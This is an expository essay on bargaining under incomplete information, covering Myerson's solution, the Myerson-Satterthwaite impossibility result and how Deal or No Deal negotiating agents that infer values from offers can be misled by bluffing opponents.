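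*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) uses three axioms. One is a version of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Another, probability invariance, roughly requires two problems to have the same solution if every choice has the same expected payoffs in both. The third concerns random dictatorship, in which a fair coin decides who may dictate the terms, as long as the other player would still accept them.

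Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* explains this idea with a seller whose object is worth nothing to her and $10 to a buyer. The seller would set the price at $10, and the buyer would set it at $0. If a coin toss decides who sets the price, each expects to gain $5, as under Nash's rule.

Now suppose that only the seller knows the object's quality. A good object is worth $5 to her and $10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth $0 to her and $5 to the buyer, who thinks it is 40% likely to be good. The seller could demand two kinds of terms:

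| Terms | Seller's gain if good | Seller's gain if bad |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed price of $7 | $2 | $7 |
| $10 if she calls it good, but with only a 50% chance of a sale; $5 if she calls it bad | $2.50 | $5 |

The second offer removes her incentive to lie. If the object is bad, she gets $5 by telling the truth and an average of $5 by lying.

The seller can't demand whichever terms suit her. If she asked for $7 only when the object was bad, the buyer would infer that it was bad and refuse, because a bad object is worth only $5 to him. Her demand has to be a compromise between what she wants and what she would have wanted with an object of the other quality. Salamanca, following Myerson, argues that she should make the second offer whether the object is good or bad, because the buyer can accept it whatever he infers from it. Keeping her honest means that half the sales of good objects don't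 happen, although each would have created $5 of value.

Myerson's general solution is efficient and equitable in "virtual utility", which adjusts players' payoffs to account for the incentives needed to keep them honest. Models of haggling also give it some support. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) analyses a two-stage bargaining game and finds that, as the obstacles to bargaining vanish, every limiting outcome that is efficient given what each player knows belongs to Myerson's solution. But the paper assumes that private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out the agreement, whereas players in Deal or No Deal never have to prove their values.

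### Some worthwhile trades have to fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this kind of waste is often unavoidable. In their model, a seller and a buyer bargain over one indivisible object. Each knows only their own valuation, and the two valuations are independent and can fall anywhere in their respective ranges. If the ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone has to take part at an expected loss.

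The proof covers every possible procedure, including long exchanges of offers. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their values, work out how they would have played, and carry out the result. Neither side could gain by lying to the mediator, because they could then have gained by acting differently in the original game, which an equilibrium rules out. So the proof only needs to show that no incentive-compatible mediator can be fully efficient.

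Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even the best procedure then produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. This happens in only 56% of the cases where a trade would help, but the players still get 84% of the possible gains because these are the most valuable trades. Making every worthwhile trade happen would take an average subsidy of 1/6, as much as the trades are worth.

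A simple game reaches this limit. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a seller with valuation *v* asks for (2/3)*v* + 1/4, and a buyer with valuation *w* offers (2/3)*w* + 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although they could have shared a gain of 0.2.

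The theorem doesn't apply directly to Deal or No Deal, which has several items, whole-number values and no money. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the object has only a few possible values. If it is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is also possible when the value of money to each party can vary with their wealth, as long as their preferences don't depend too strongly on private information. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the setting to two assets, which is closer to a pool of books, hats and balls.

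### Agents that read values from offers

An agent that infers its opponent's values from offers gives the opponent a reason to make misleading ones. In the game with two hats, Alice might ask for balls early to make Bob's agent believe that she cares less about the hats than she does. If the agent believes the false values from the earlier example, it will think that leaving her only the hats gives a product of 2 × 10 = 20, and that giving her two balls as well raises it to 36. An agent that maximises the product will then give up 4 of its own points for a deal it thinks is fairer. A selfish agent with the same false belief would make this concession only if it expected her to refuse anything less.

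Li and colleagues' experiments don't show how vulnerable their agents are to misleading offers. None of the opponents in their test of learned beliefs had trained to make such offers, and each person played each agent only once, so nobody could practise misleading the same agent across games.

Training against a pool of policies may offer some protection against bluffing. If some policies in the pool bluff, the generative model can learn to give less weight to bluffers' offers. But it will then also give less weight to the same offers from honest players, who may find it harder to show what they want. A direct test would be to freeze the finished agent, train a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it, and check how much of that opponent's gain comes from misleading offers.
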